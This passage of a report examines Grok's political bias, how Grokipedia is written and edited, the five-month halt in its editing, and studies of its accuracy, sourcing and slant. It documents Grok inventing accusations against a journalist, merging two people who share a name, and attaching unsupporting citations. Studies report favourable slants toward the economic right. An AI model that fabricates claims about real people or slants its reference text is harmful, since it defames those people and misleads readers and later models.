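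The scores of 0.36 and 20.4% are not comparable, so they do not show that Grok improved. The first is an average on a three-step scale, while the second is a rate from a test that also counts opinions Grok expresses where it should stay neutral. Neither score shows the direction of the bias, so a model could switch from favouring the left to favouring the right by the same amount and keep the same score.

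In another test, for the Grok 4.20 card, xAI took real user questions and wrote versions of each in which the user held opposite beliefs. In a question about UFO sightings, for example, one user thinks aliens are real and another thinks they aren't. Grok's answers differed substantially in 35% of the pairs, about the same as for Grok 4. If Grok also adapts to its users' political beliefs, a survey's wording or xAI's choice of test questions can make it appear slanted.

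Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* compared Grok 4 with GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 on a seven-point political scale, using questions partly generated by a model. Such a test can rank Grok among its competitors at one time, but showing that Grok itself has shifted requires asking successive versions the same questions.

Even when Grok's answers change, the cause is hard to isolate. The New York Times could connect shifts in the answers to Grok's instructions because xAI publishes the system prompts of its consumer products. xAI does not publish its training corpus, so outsiders are much more likely to notice a change to the prompt than a change to the data.

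Outsiders can also compare two versions of Grok through xAI's developer API, using the same system prompt and switching off the search tools. If the answers still differ, the cause lies in the models, but it could be new pretraining text, new fine-tuning examples or different rewards in reinforcement learning. It could also be text generated by another company's models, since Musk acknowledged in 2026 that xAI had partly trained Grok on the output of OpenAI's models.

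A better test would compare the base models before any post-training, but the company has not released those behind Grok 4 and its successors. Even if a newer base model were more conservative or more accurate, leaving pages out could still explain the change. To attribute the change to rewriting, the company would have to train two otherwise identical models, one on the original pages and one on Grok's corrected versions.

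## How is Grokipedia written, edited and used?

SpaceXAI keeps Grok's training corpus private, but anyone can read Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia that Grok writes and edits. Many of its articles began as Wikipedia pages, so outsiders can compare the two versions to see what Grok changed.

### From a conference stage to a website

David Sacks urged Musk to publish a corrected Wikipedia, and suggested the name Grokipedia, while interviewing him at the All-In Summit in September 2025. Sacks was a host of the All-In podcast and the White House adviser on AI at the time. Musk announced the project on X on 30 September. According to Engadget's *X's Grokipedia is online after it briefly crashed out*, he called it "a necessary step towards the xAI goal of understanding the Universe", and in October he delayed the launch "to do more work to purge out the propaganda".

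By then Musk had been quarrelling with Wikipedia for about three years. He spoke fondly of it on its 20th anniversary in 2021, but in 2022 he said it was "losing its objectivity", and in 2023 he offered it a billion dollars to rename itself "Dickipedia". In December 2024 he urged people to stop donating to "Wokepedia". A month later he attacked its description of his gesture at Trump's second inauguration, which many people thought resembled a Nazi salute. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), Musk believes Wikipedia is an extension of legacy media propaganda. He made a similar complaint about Grok in June 2025, when he accused it of parroting the legacy media.

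Musk described the method on the All-In podcast at the end of October, a few days after the launch. In a machine-made transcript, Speak's *Elon Musk*, he says xAI first trained a version of Grok to think critically. It had to break an argument down into its basic assumptions, judge whether they were likely to be true and free of contradiction, and check whether the conclusion followed. xAI then told this version to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete". Musk said the added context was meant to deal with half-truths, which he now called propaganda.

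Training of this kind should help Grok spot bad arguments. But much of an encyclopedia consists of single facts that logic can't establish, such as the year a cotton mill opened. For those, what Grok writes depends on which web pages it finds and which of them it relies on.

One host asked whether developers needed a benchmark to measure how far training data, such as Common Crawl or Reddit, departs from the truth. Musk replied that plenty of tests already existed and that he was completely confident Grokipedia would succeed, because Wikipedia was "not a very good product". He did not name any test that xAI had run on the rewritten pages.

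Grokipedia went online on 27 October 2025 as version 0.1. The next day it had 885,279 articles, according to Fortune, while the English Wikipedia had more than 7 million. Some were nearly identical to the Wikipedia articles they came from and carried a note that xAI had adapted them. Version 0.2 followed in November. Basenor's *Grokipedia Calls for Community Edits* (2026), a company blog post, reports that Grokipedia then gained about 4 million articles in ten days of January and had 6.1 million by 5 February. That is more than four new articles a second, far too many for people to have checked before publication. The total was still a little over 6 million in August.

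Grokipedia and the corpus plan share a basic procedure, but Grokipedia is a public product that xAI could publish without training any model on it. Nobody has shown that xAI trains Grok on Grokipedia.

Grokipedia is also tiny compared with a training corpus. Even if its articles averaged 10,000 tokens, 6 million of them would total 60 billion tokens, or about 0.6% of the 10 trillion or more in the corpus for Grok 4.5. Encyclopedia articles are the easiest kind of text to correct, because each has a defined subject and is supposed to be accurate. A web crawl is full of sermons, product reviews and arguments between strangers, and it is much less clear what a corrected version of those would look like.

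### Readers suggest, Grok decides

People can't edit Grokipedia articles directly. A logged-in reader highlights a passage, proposes a change and cites sources, and Grok approves or rejects the suggestion. Approved suggestions are supposed to go into the article. In November 2025, according to PolitiFact, readers couldn't see which edits Grok had made, but each article later gained a public log of suggestions and decisions. LSE Impact Blog (2025) described Grok's criteria as "opaque to users", and Hart called the results messy in *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*.

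The log gives Grok's reasons for each decision, and a case from early 2026 shows how much those reasons can vary. Charlie Savage, a New York Times reporter, found that his Grokipedia entry contained criticism of him that Grok had made up. According to one passage, a National Review writer accused Savage on 4 August 2020 of quoting selectively, in a Times article of 30 July, from a former FBI lawyer's plea agreement, but neither the National Review article nor the Times article exists.

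*Fixing Grokipedia’s Fake News* (Savage, 2026) describes how an experienced Wikipedia editor, using the pseudonym Virginia Belmont, tried to get the entry corrected. She asked Grok to read Savage's blog post about the errors and make any necessary changes. Grok refused, replying that the request was too vague and that the blog post was a self-published source with no independent confirmation, written by a man with a motive to remove criticism.

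Savage thought this reasonable as a general policy but useless against invented events, because no authoritative source reports that something never happened. Belmont tried again with a request about the selective-quotation passage alone, this time adding a Justice Department press release about the plea agreement, dated 19 August, almost three weeks after the supposed Times article. Grok deleted the passage. It also described the blog post as reliable because it came from the subject of the article, which had been its reason for discounting the post the first time.

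Grok made the right decision on the second attempt, when it had better evidence. But a false claim had entered the article with no real source, and removing it took two attempts and a government document. Most invented claims don't contain a date that a public record can contradict. If a false claim were in a training corpus, the people it described would not know there was anything to complain about.

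Grok also suggests edits, which it then reviews itself. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University used a live feed on Grokipedia to collect edits from the site's launch in October 2025 to January 2026. Grok's own suggestions rose sharply in December, and Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) reported in February that they made up more than three-quarters of the total. Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from humans. CJR doesn't give the number of edits behind these percentages. The median decision time was about three minutes.

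So Grok does not automatically approve its own suggestions. But the acceptance rates don't show whether it rejects the right ones, since an error that leads Grok to propose an edit may also lead it to approve the edit. CJR's examples show both good and bad judgement. When Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic member of Congress, refused an interview with a Fox News host, Grok proposed adding this to her entry, then rejected the suggestion because the episode was a "minor interpersonal conflict". On 31 January, Grok proposed adding to Musk's entry that the files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned him, although a batch released the day before mentioned him several times. CJR does not report whether Grok accepted that suggestion.

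Many of Grok's proposals seemed to come from trending topics and the day's news on X. Ryan McGrady, a researcher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told CJR that Musk almost seemed to be building a "vertically integrated, centrally controlled knowledge production system". Retraining Grok on that system's output would add another stage under the same owner.

### The rewrite, the halt and the restart

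In the summer of 2026, a researcher watching Grokipedia's edit requests noticed that some had been waiting for more than six weeks. DiResta and Robertson (2026) investigated and published their findings on the legal and security site Lawfare as *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*. They first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, so they suggested adding that SpaceX had gone public on 12 June. Other users had already made the same suggestion, but none had received a decision.

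DiResta and Robertson then collected a large sample of pages. Grokipedia publishes no ranking of its articles, but its search box suggests the most-viewed pages whose titles contain a given word. They entered the 10,000 most common title words and collected 301,035 pages, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Of these, 34,519 had at least one suggested edit, with 225,496 suggestions in all. Although the method favours popular pages, almost nine in ten had no suggested edit from a human or Grok.

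Grok's two editing accounts made 57.8% of the suggestions. This is lower than the Tow Center's figure, perhaps because the new sample also covered months in which only humans were still submitting. Thirteen people made 42.6% of all human suggestions, nearly 40,000 between them, and one submitted more than 8,000.

The dates in the edit logs and in archived copies of the site show that the editing system shut down in stages:

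| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Between 12 January and 5 March | The live feed of edits stops working |
| 14 March | A mass rewrite appears to change articles across the site |
| 22 March | Last date on which approved edits go into articles |
| March to mid-April | Grok's accounts stop suggesting edits |
| 24 April | Articles appear to stop changing |
| 25 April | Last decisions on suggestions |
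| Late September | Grok starts checking articles and suggestions again |
| 30 September | Version 0.3 |

The mass rewrite also damaged the record of earlier edits. Each suggestion is tied to the exact passage the reader highlighted, and many of those passages no longer existed after 14 March. The logging system then changed old decisions from accepted to rejected, with the message "Highlighted section not found". DiResta and Robertson found this by comparing the live site with the Tow Center's earlier data. The entry for the actress Prunella Scales had ten approved edits from launch week. Nine now appeared as rejected, although the article seemed to include the changes.

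This makes the log an unreliable measure of Grok's judgement. DiResta and Robertson calculate that Grok approved or implemented 76.5% of factual suggestions before the halt. If their count includes the relabelled edits as rejections, the true rate was higher. A company that rewrote a whole corpus several times would have the same problem on a much larger scale, because a record of corrections to particular sentences is of little use once those sentences are gone.

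After the halt, readers kept sending about 216 suggestions a week, and 13,002 were waiting for a decision when DiResta and Robertson collected their data. Grok had approved another 8,658 that had never reached the articles, according to PPC Land. At 216 a week, suggestions made since late April would account for only about 3,000 of the 13,002, so most of the backlog must be older. This suggests that Grok was leaving many suggestions undecided even while the system was running.

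DiResta and Robertson rule out a flood of spam as the cause, since 97% of suggestions were labelled as factual updates. But the label only records the kind of change requested, which doesn't prove that the request was sound, and the Tow Center had found spam, vandalism and political lobbying among the edits. There is better evidence that the company switched the system off. On ChatGPT's entry, Grok approved twelve suggestions on 24 April and has no recorded decision on anything submitted later. Grok's own accounts had already become inactive by then. The same thing happened on political entries and on the page of a second-division football club, and none of about 480 articles with archived copies from before and after 24 April showed any change to the main text.

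The company gave no public reason. One frequent contributor wrote that someone he took for an xAI employee had acknowledged the problem but could not give him an update. Musk had stopped posting about Grokipedia in February, soon after saying it was "growing like kelp on steroids" and asking users to help make it accurate.

Editing resumed in September. *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (CHIP Online, Turkey, 2026) reported that Grok was again rechecking some entries and processing readers' suggestions. Grok checked the entries on Barack Obama and Musk among the first, according to Монахова's *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска*. Version 0.3 followed within days. Its new home page has featured articles, popular articles and a list of the latest edits, and a redesigned page shows a larger number of recent changes at once, according to IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本*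 (2026). The style of the articles stayed much the same.

For about five months, Grokipedia could not correct errors or record new events. Musk has talked about preserving it in stone and sending copies into space. A rewritten training corpus would also go out of date, and the company would have to keep paying for the computing Grok would need to maintain it.

### How far the text travels

Similarweb, which estimates web traffic, put Grokipedia's visits in June 2026 at 6.7 million and ranked it 11,022nd among the world's websites. DiResta and Robertson found that Grokipedia's own counters showed more than 83 million views for the Obama entry and 16 million for Musk's. At June's rate, the entire site would have had only about 60 million visits since its launch, so the counters are poor evidence of human readership. They probably include many automated requests, some of which may come from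 crawlers that collect text for AI companies.

Musk expected Google to bring in more readers as people linked to Grokipedia and clicked on it, raising its ranking. On the October podcast he complained that, a day after the launch, a search for Grokipedia had produced only the question "did you mean Wikipedia?", and said he had texted Google's chief executive about it. The site did rise at first. SEO Engico, a search-marketing firm, estimated that clicks from Google rose from 19 in November 2025 to about 3.2 million a month by January 2026. In early February Grokipedia's visibility fell sharply, and by the middle of the month Wikipedia ranked above it even in searches for "Grokipedia".

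Grokipedia's search visibility fell in February, recovered, and fell again in August. PPC Land connected the August fall with the halt in editing, since search engines tend to favour fresh pages. The halt may have contributed, but it can't explain the February fall, because Grok was still editing then.

Chatbots with search tools also bring Grokipedia's text to people who never visit the site. In January 2026 The Guardian found that GPT-5.2, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, cited Grokipedia in some answers. The Verge found citations to it in several Google products, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity, mostly in answers to obscure or very specific questions. Few other pages cover such questions, so a reader is less likely to find an account that contradicts Grok's.

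In March the search-analytics company Ahrefs counted about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers. ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode produced the most, with fewer from Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews. Wikipedia had roughly 25 million, about 70 times as many. The count predates the halt in editing and Grokipedia's August fall in Google's rankings, so the figure could be quite different now.

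When a chatbot cites a page in this way, it finds and reads the page while answering, which does not change the model. Its next answer may draw on a different page. Grokipedia would have a more lasting influence if another company trained a model on its text, because that model could then repeat what it had learned without doing a search or naming the source.

The simplest way for Grokipedia's text to get into another company's corpus is an ordinary web crawl, which may be how it reached Grok 4.5. Filters that select well-organised, informative prose would probably let much of it through. Developers also remove near-duplicates, which could eliminate many of the articles that xAI copied almost unchanged from Wikipedia and keep the ones that Grok had altered most.

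Developers could also download a full copy of version 0.1. *What did Elon change?* (2025), a comparison of Grokipedia with Wikipedia, released it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. On launch day Musk wrote that anyone could use Grokipedia "for anything at no cost", according to an early version of Wikipedia's article about it. The formal terms are narrower. Most articles now carry a licence that allows research and other non-commercial use, as well as commercial use within xAI's rules. Articles adapted from Wikipedia keep Wikipedia's licence.

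Grokipedia's text could also enter training data indirectly. People post chatbots' answers online, where crawlers find them, and developers train new models on text written by older ones. If an answer drew on Grokipedia but someone posted it without the citation, a developer who had blocked Grokipedia's address would still collect the claim. Wikipedia's volunteers have closed one such route by rejecting Grokipedia as a source, partly because the two encyclopedias could otherwise cite each other.

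No other developer is known to have deliberately trained a model on Grokipedia. If one has collected it by accident, its copy won't include later corrections. A crawler that visited Savage's entry in January 2026 would have saved the accusation about the plea agreement, and a model trained on that copy could still repeat it, even though Grok has since deleted the passage.

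## How accurate and how slanted is Grokipedia?

Grokipedia is the best available test of factual rewriting. A complete test would count the errors in Wikipedia's and Grokipedia's versions of the same articles. Most researchers have instead measured features that a computer can compare across thousands of pages, such as changes in wording, the websites an article cites and the political leaning of its sentences. One study checked a sample of claims. Several journalists and specialists have also reviewed an article on a subject they know well, often the one about themselves.

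### How much Grok changed, and where

Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis published the first comparison of nearly the whole site, *What did Elon change?*, in November 2025. They collected 883,858 articles, or 99.8% of Grokipedia, within three days of the launch and matched them by title with Wikipedia's. (Triedman also works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, a business owned by the foundation behind Wikipedia, but did this research independently.)

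The researchers cut each article into overlapping passages of 250 tokens and used a small model to turn each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They measured the similarity of two passages by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. About 56% of the articles carried a notice that xAI had adapted them from Wikipedia, and their average similarity to their Wikipedia counterparts was 0.90. The rest averaged 0.77 and were usually much longer, though some also contained passages copied word for word.

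These scores measure how much Grok changed the text, not whether it became more accurate. Correcting the opening year of the invented Halvern mill from 1874 to 1847 would hardly affect the similarity score, while adding an accurate section on the mill's owners could lower it a lot.

Grok changed Wikipedia's most-edited pages more heavily. *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 17,790 of Wikipedia's 20,000 most-edited articles with their Grokipedia counterparts. The pairs fell into two distinct groups, with 34% very similar and 66% divergent. In the divergent group, Grokipedia's articles were longer, averaging 8,983 words to Wikipedia's 6,915, and much harder to read. A standard readability formula put them at postgraduate level and Wikipedia's at American 11th-grade level.

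In *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) studied which pages Grok rewrote, counting an article as rewritten if it lacked the notice that it was adapted from Wikipedia. Grok was more likely to rewrite pages with many references and pages that Wikipedia's editors had recently fought over, and less likely to rewrite the most-viewed pages. Triedman and Mantzarlis found a similar pattern in a random sample of 30,000 articles, where the rewriting was concentrated on Wikipedia's best articles and on biographies, politics, society and history.

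Grok therefore did much of its rewriting on the pages Wikipedia's volunteers had worked on most. These pages have plenty of sources to check against, but they probably contain fewer plain mistakes than neglected pages about villages or minor footballers. This focus makes more sense if xAI mainly wanted to change how Wikipedia treats contested subjects than if it mainly wanted to remove errors.

Even on those subjects, Grok mostly kept the same account of events. Hadad and colleagues used software to extract who does what to whom from articles on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories, and the resulting networks were largely the same in both encyclopedias. The differences were in evaluative language, including the amount of praise and the emphasis on conflict in the opening sections of some articles.

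### What the articles cite

Grokipedia cites about twice as many sources as Wikipedia does in the matching articles, according to Triedman and Mantzarlis, but a larger share of them are poor. To rate the sources, they used Wikipedia's Perennial Sources list, on which its editors record their verdicts on 880 frequently discussed websites:

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
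| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to blacklisted sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, only articles without the adaptation notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |

The last two rows look the worst partly because of length, since an article with more citations has more chances to include a bad one. The shares of citations are a fairer comparison. More than four-fifths of the citations on both sites fall outside these three categories, mostly because the list does not cover the cited website.

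Wikipedia was also bound to do well on this test, because its own editors wrote the list and discourage citing the sources they rated poorly. Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore repeated the comparison with reliability scores that other researchers had compiled from outside ratings. Websites scoring at least 0.6 out of 1 received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Wikipedia still did better, though by a smaller margin, so its sourcing rules can't fully explain the gap.

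On the most-edited pages, Grokipedia also has fewer references per 1,000 words than Wikipedia. Mohammadi and Yasseri counted 20, compared with 35.

In *Epistemic Substitution*, Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026) sorted nearly 600,000 citations from 1,000 pairs of heavily edited articles collected in September 2026. Grokipedia also relied proportionally less than Wikipedia on academic work and journalism, and more on user-generated content and on publications by think tanks and campaigning organisations.

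This seems to contradict Triedman and Mantzarlis, who found that 19 of the 100 websites Grokipedia cites most are academic, compared with only two of Wikipedia's top 100. But they classified only those top websites, while Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified each cited work, so a scholarly book counted as academic even if the link went to Google Books. Mehdizadeh and colleagues also used a smaller sample that was almost a year newer. Their result is the better guide to heavily edited pages, although they stress that a source's type is not a measure of its quality.

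### A check of the claims themselves

A sentence can be true or false whatever the quality of its source. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, came closer to measuring accuracy by checking individual claims. They took the 1,000 most-edited Wikipedia articles that also exist on Grokipedia and had a model, GPT-4.1 nano, extract up to ten claims from each Grokipedia version. The model then compared each claim with Wikipedia's article on the subject, and again with pages from 133 selected websites, excluding Wikipedia. It labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence.

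| Evidence used | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 79.1% | 1.8% | 19.1% |
| Selected websites | 73.4% | 1.7% | 24.9% |

Outright contradictions were rare. The larger problem was that the evidence didn't show whether between a fifth and a quarter of the claims were true. Some of these must be accurate details that Wikipedia leaves out, the kind Musk wanted Grok to add.

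The comparison with Wikipedia can't show whether the rewriting helped. If Wikipedia had the wrong opening year for the mill, the model would mark Grok's correction as refuted and a copy of the error as supported. The check against other websites avoids this problem, but Saeed and Razniewski did not run Wikipedia's own text through it, so 1.7% could be an improvement or a decline.

The judging model also made mistakes. A human reviewed 99 of its verdicts on the Wikipedia comparison, 33 with each label, and counted only 24 refuted claims to the model's 33. The model may be too quick to call a claim refuted.

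Saeed and Razniewski compared Grokipedia with an encyclopedia that they had GPT-5 mini write from memory. Wikipedia supported 86.0% of the GPT-5 mini encyclopedia's claims and refuted 0.8%, both better than Grokipedia's results. The small model's surprising advantage may be due to article length. Its articles averaged about 2,000 words and Grokipedia's about 7,400, and a short article can stick to the central facts, which are the easiest to confirm.

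### Copied errors, new errors and mistaken identity

Some of the errors in the individual cases were already in Wikipedia, and Grok failed to remove them. Others are new, and Grok either made them up or took them from another website. In a third group, Grok combined facts about different people. Only the last two groups come from the rewriting, though the Wikipedia errors also count against a process that was supposed to delete them.

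*What did Elon change?* gives a small example of copying. Wikipedia's article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India said that it was "Commissioned on 1996", and Grok left the same mistake near the top of Grokipedia's article. This grammatical mistake doesn't mislead readers, but nobody has estimated how many factual errors Grok copied in the same way.

Copying can also make accurate text harder to check. In *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*, Tuquero (2025) reported for PolitiFact that Grokipedia's article on Monday was a 96% match with Wikipedia's but omitted all 22 of its references.

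Tuquero also found faults in what Grok had added. Grokipedia's article on the singer Feist said that her father had died in May 2021 but cited a 2017 ranking of Canadian indie songs, which can't support the claim, though the claim may still be true. In an article on the military concept of the culminating point, otherwise copied from Wikipedia, Grok cited the wrong chapter of Carl von Clausewitz's book. Human checkers make mistakes as well. PolitiFact said Grokipedia had the order of the Nobel ceremony wrong, but withdrew the claim three weeks later because Grokipedia had been right.

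Some new errors seem to come from failing to reconcile sources from different dates. Grokipedia's article on Wikipedia correctly said that it had more than 7 million English articles in October 2025, but further down gave "over 6.8 million" for the same month, as Chappell (2025) noted for NPR. In *Nine Based Takes on Grokipedia*, Steven Pruitt, who has made the most edits to the English Wikipedia, told Harrison that his Grokipedia entry listed an employer he had already left. His Wikipedia page did not have that error. Harrison suspects that Grok relies on pages people write about themselves, such as LinkedIn profiles.

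In his piece *Grokipedia*, Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia and now one of its leading critics, traced several of the encyclopedia's inaccuracies to bad sources. He thought Grok could not second-guess sources as a person would, especially when they disagreed. He suggested that Grok list the points it was unsure of and put them to people who know the subject. Grok's difficulty in judging sources is a serious problem for the corpus plan, which requires it to overrule sources when they are wrong.

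Bill Adair, the journalist who founded PolitiFact, made the most thorough count of errors in a single Grokipedia article. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) found 32 errors in his own entry, which was labelled "fact-checked by Grok". He classed only seven as hallucinations, including an award from Manhattan College and the claim that PolitiFact began by checking a mayoral race in Tampa. Adair found no errors in Wikipedia's article about him, so none of the 32 can have come from there.

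Adair's error count is far higher than the figures in *LLMpedia* would suggest. If his 5,600-word entry contained 300 claims and 1.8% of them were false, it would have five or six errors. Several things could explain the difference. Adair knows his own life and could recognise mistakes that a model would have to label as lacking evidence. The model also examined no more than ten claims per article. And Grok has much more material to work from on the 1,000 most-edited subjects than on a journalism professor.

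Charlie Savage's entry had fewer problems, but they were more serious. Savage (2026) shows in *Grokipedia’s Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)* that the invented accusation about a plea agreement reversed the roles in a real dispute. In August 2020 he criticised a National Review writer for getting facts wrong, and the writer conceded the main point.

Another paragraph cited a blog post by Charlie Dunlap, a law professor, as evidence that Savage's book on the Obama administration was biased in the administration's favour. Dunlap had complained that Savage wrote too little about military lawyers, and said in the same post that he did not think Savage was biased against them. This error is harder to catch than an invented article because the post exists and does criticise the book, so a checker has to read it closely to see that the criticism is a different one.

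Grok's worst mistake about Adair was to combine him with a baseball player of the same name, Marion Danne "Bill" Adair, who died in 2002. The subject of a second Grokipedia article, titled "Bill Adair", plays minor-league baseball, coaches, briefly manages the Chicago White Sox in 1970, and then becomes a journalist, founds PolitiFact and teaches at Duke University. The journalist found too many errors in this article to count.

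Checking claims one at a time may not catch this kind of error. Searches for "Bill Adair managed the White Sox in 1970" and "Bill Adair founded PolitiFact" would both turn up good evidence, because each claim is true of a different man. To see the mistake, Grok would have to notice that the sources describe two men, either before it starts writing or when it reads the finished article as a whole. A rewritten corpus would carry the same risk for every pair of people, towns or companies that share a name.

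### What the rewriting improved

Adair would have given Grok's prose a D in one of his writing courses, but he thinks Wikipedia's editors could learn from Grok. Wikipedia's article about him is only 700 words long, dwells on trivial events and contains no criticism of his work. He writes that Grok is good at finding small facts in obscure corners of the internet and can add balance where an article needs it. Savage found that the basic facts in Grokipedia's article about him were accurate and more detailed than Wikipedia's, including the level of honours he received with his degree.

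Reviewers have been kinder still about articles on less political subjects. In *Analyzing the Mistakes in Grokipedia's Entry for Alliterative Verse* (2025), an enthusiast for modern alliterative verse whose own work Grokipedia often cites found many true statements and no outright hallucinations. He thought the entry might help a lay reader, but also called it "dangerously almost accurate". Triedman and Mantzarlis preferred Grokipedia's article on the actress Ellen David because it summarised her career and put her roles in a table, while Wikipedia listed her films in one long sentence.

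People tend to write about an entry because something in it annoyed or surprised them, so these reviews aren't a random sample. They show what kinds of errors and improvements occur, but not how often.

No study has measured the net change in errors per article, meaning the errors Grok added minus those it removed. Adair's article had a net gain of 32 errors, because Wikipedia's version had none. To get a figure for the whole site, researchers would need to draw article pairs at random and have the same people check both versions against independent evidence, without knowing which was which. They would also have to record the accurate information that Grok deleted, because checking only the new text would miss it.

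An article that grows from 700 to 5,600 words can have more errors than before but fewer per thousand words, so it would matter whether the result was reported as a total or a rate. A reader looking up one fact, or a developer training a model on the text, would care more about the rate.

No one has measured how often Grok was correct where it contradicted Wikipedia. At launch, articles with the adaptation notice had a public log of the changes Grok had made to Wikipedia's text, but Triedman and Mantzarlis could not collect it and left it for later work. Checking a few hundred of those changes by hand would give better evidence about factual rewriting than any of the similarity scores.

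### False statements, sources and emphasis

Some Grokipedia articles are slanted because they contain falsehoods, some because they draw on partisan sources, and some because of what they put first and emphasize.

Savage's entry contained a slanted falsehood, that the Washington Examiner, a conservative news outlet, had demanded a retraction from him. The Examiner did attack him in early 2022, for an article about a misreading of a court filing. But after a lawyer for The New York Times sent two letters of complaint, it was the Examiner that corrected one of its claims and added an editor's note of regret. Savage thinks Grok was instructed to include conservative criticism and invents some when it can't find any. This fits the pattern of errors in his entry, but he can't confirm it because xAI has not published the instructions it used to write Grokipedia.

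Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites* gives the example of Grokipedia's entry on the "Clinton body count", a conspiracy theory that blames Bill and Hillary Clinton for a series of deaths. The entry cites InfoWars, Alex Jones's conspiracy website, as one of the "alternative media platforms" that kept the story going. The statement may well be accurate, since InfoWars did publish such lists. But the wording makes InfoWars sound like an ordinary news outlet, and the citation sends readers there. Counts of bad sources need some caution, because an encyclopedia can also cite a propagandist to document propaganda.

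Mohammadi and Yasseri measured the political orientation of the news media that each encyclopedia cites. In the articles that Grok had changed most, the cited media were further to the right on average, especially on religion, history, and literature and art. But many articles moved to the left, and the outlets that Grokipedia cited most often still leaned left overall.

Wikipedia and Grokipedia both report that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law in April 2019 banning abortion once a doctor can detect a heartbeat. Grokipedia's sentence begins with the words "A longstanding pro-life advocate", which state nothing false but change the emphasis. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, ran both sentences through a classifier that estimates the probability that a sentence's author supports conservatives. The classifier gave 0.000005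 for Wikipedia's sentence and 0.9999996 for Grokipedia's.

The jump also shows how crude the classifier is. Calling a politician a longstanding opponent of abortion describes his position, and a liberal writer could describe him the same way. Koch and Posztos acknowledge that the classifier can't distinguish describing a view from sharing it.

They applied it to biographies of American politicians in February 2026 and again in November, when they had 1,614. They scored each biography as the average probability that a sentence's author supports conservatives minus the average probability that the author supports liberals. In February, Grokipedia's version was further to the right than Wikipedia's for 89% of Republicans but only 53% of Democrats. The average shift was 0.126 for Republicans and almost zero for Democrats. It was also close to zero across all 98,013 biographies they could match,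 most of which are about people who aren't American politicians.

Koch and Posztos then compared the shifts with each politician's voting record in Congress, using a standard score that runs from negative for liberals to positive for conservatives. For the 1,022 politicians with a score, the best fit was roughly:

shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

Grokipedia thus moves the biographies of strong conservatives to the right and those of strong liberals to the left. Koch and Posztos conclude that it stretches the political spectrum rather than favouring a party, perhaps because Grok writes about each politician as that politician's supporters would. But the effect is not symmetrical, since the biography of a politician with a score of zero, the middle of the scale, moves 0.067 to the right, and only the biographies of politicians with scores below about −0.3 move left.

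They also tested whether Musk's own politics played a part. Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000 shifted by 0.172, and Republicans in similarly contested races without its money shifted by 0.156. The difference could easily be due to chance, but with only 27 and 31 politicians in the two groups, the test could have missed a modest effect. The overall pattern hardly changed between February and November, despite the mass rewrite in March.

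In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four models (Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5) rate both sites' articles on 1,394 people who had served in governments around the world. The five-point scale ran from strongly biased against the subject to strongly biased in the subject's favour. In 39% of the ratings for Grokipedia and 29.7% of those for Wikipedia, the models judged the article to be biased in either direction, more often in the subject's favour.

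The exact percentages mean little because the judges applied different standards of neutrality. DeepSeek rated 86.9% of the articles neutral, and Claude only 25%. The ranking is more reliable, since all four judges rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia. The instructions used Wikipedia's own definition of neutrality, which might have favoured Wikipedia. But when Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs, 86% of the ratings did not change.

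They also compared the ratings with experts' assessments of each politician's party. Grokipedia's articles were especially favourable to politicians from parties on the economic right and less favourable to those from socially liberal parties. Wikipedia's articles favoured politicians from socially liberal parties. By this measure, Grok replaced Wikipedia's slant with a different one that was somewhat larger overall.

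Grok 4 gave the two encyclopedias the most similar bias ratings. On a scale of bias from 0 to 2, its average rating for Grokipedia was only 0.041 higher than for Wikipedia, while Claude's was 0.239 higher. Grok may have been lenient towards text written by a model like itself, but it still rated Wikipedia as more neutral.

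## Can a model tell which statements in its sources are wrong?

Factual rewriting makes a corpus more accurate only if the model corrects more statements than it makes wrong. To correct a statement, the model has to notice the error and then find the right information, which for some errors is impossible to find.

### Where a correction could come from

Errors are easiest to notice when they contradict something else in the same text. Bayer (2025), in *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, asked ChatGPT every day for a month to find at least one error in Wikipedia's featured article, which has passed the site's strictest review. In the article on 70 Pine Street, a New York skyscraper, ChatGPT found that the summary box listed 70 floors while the opening paragraph gave 67. A vandal had apparently changed the number in 2020, and nobody had corrected it since.

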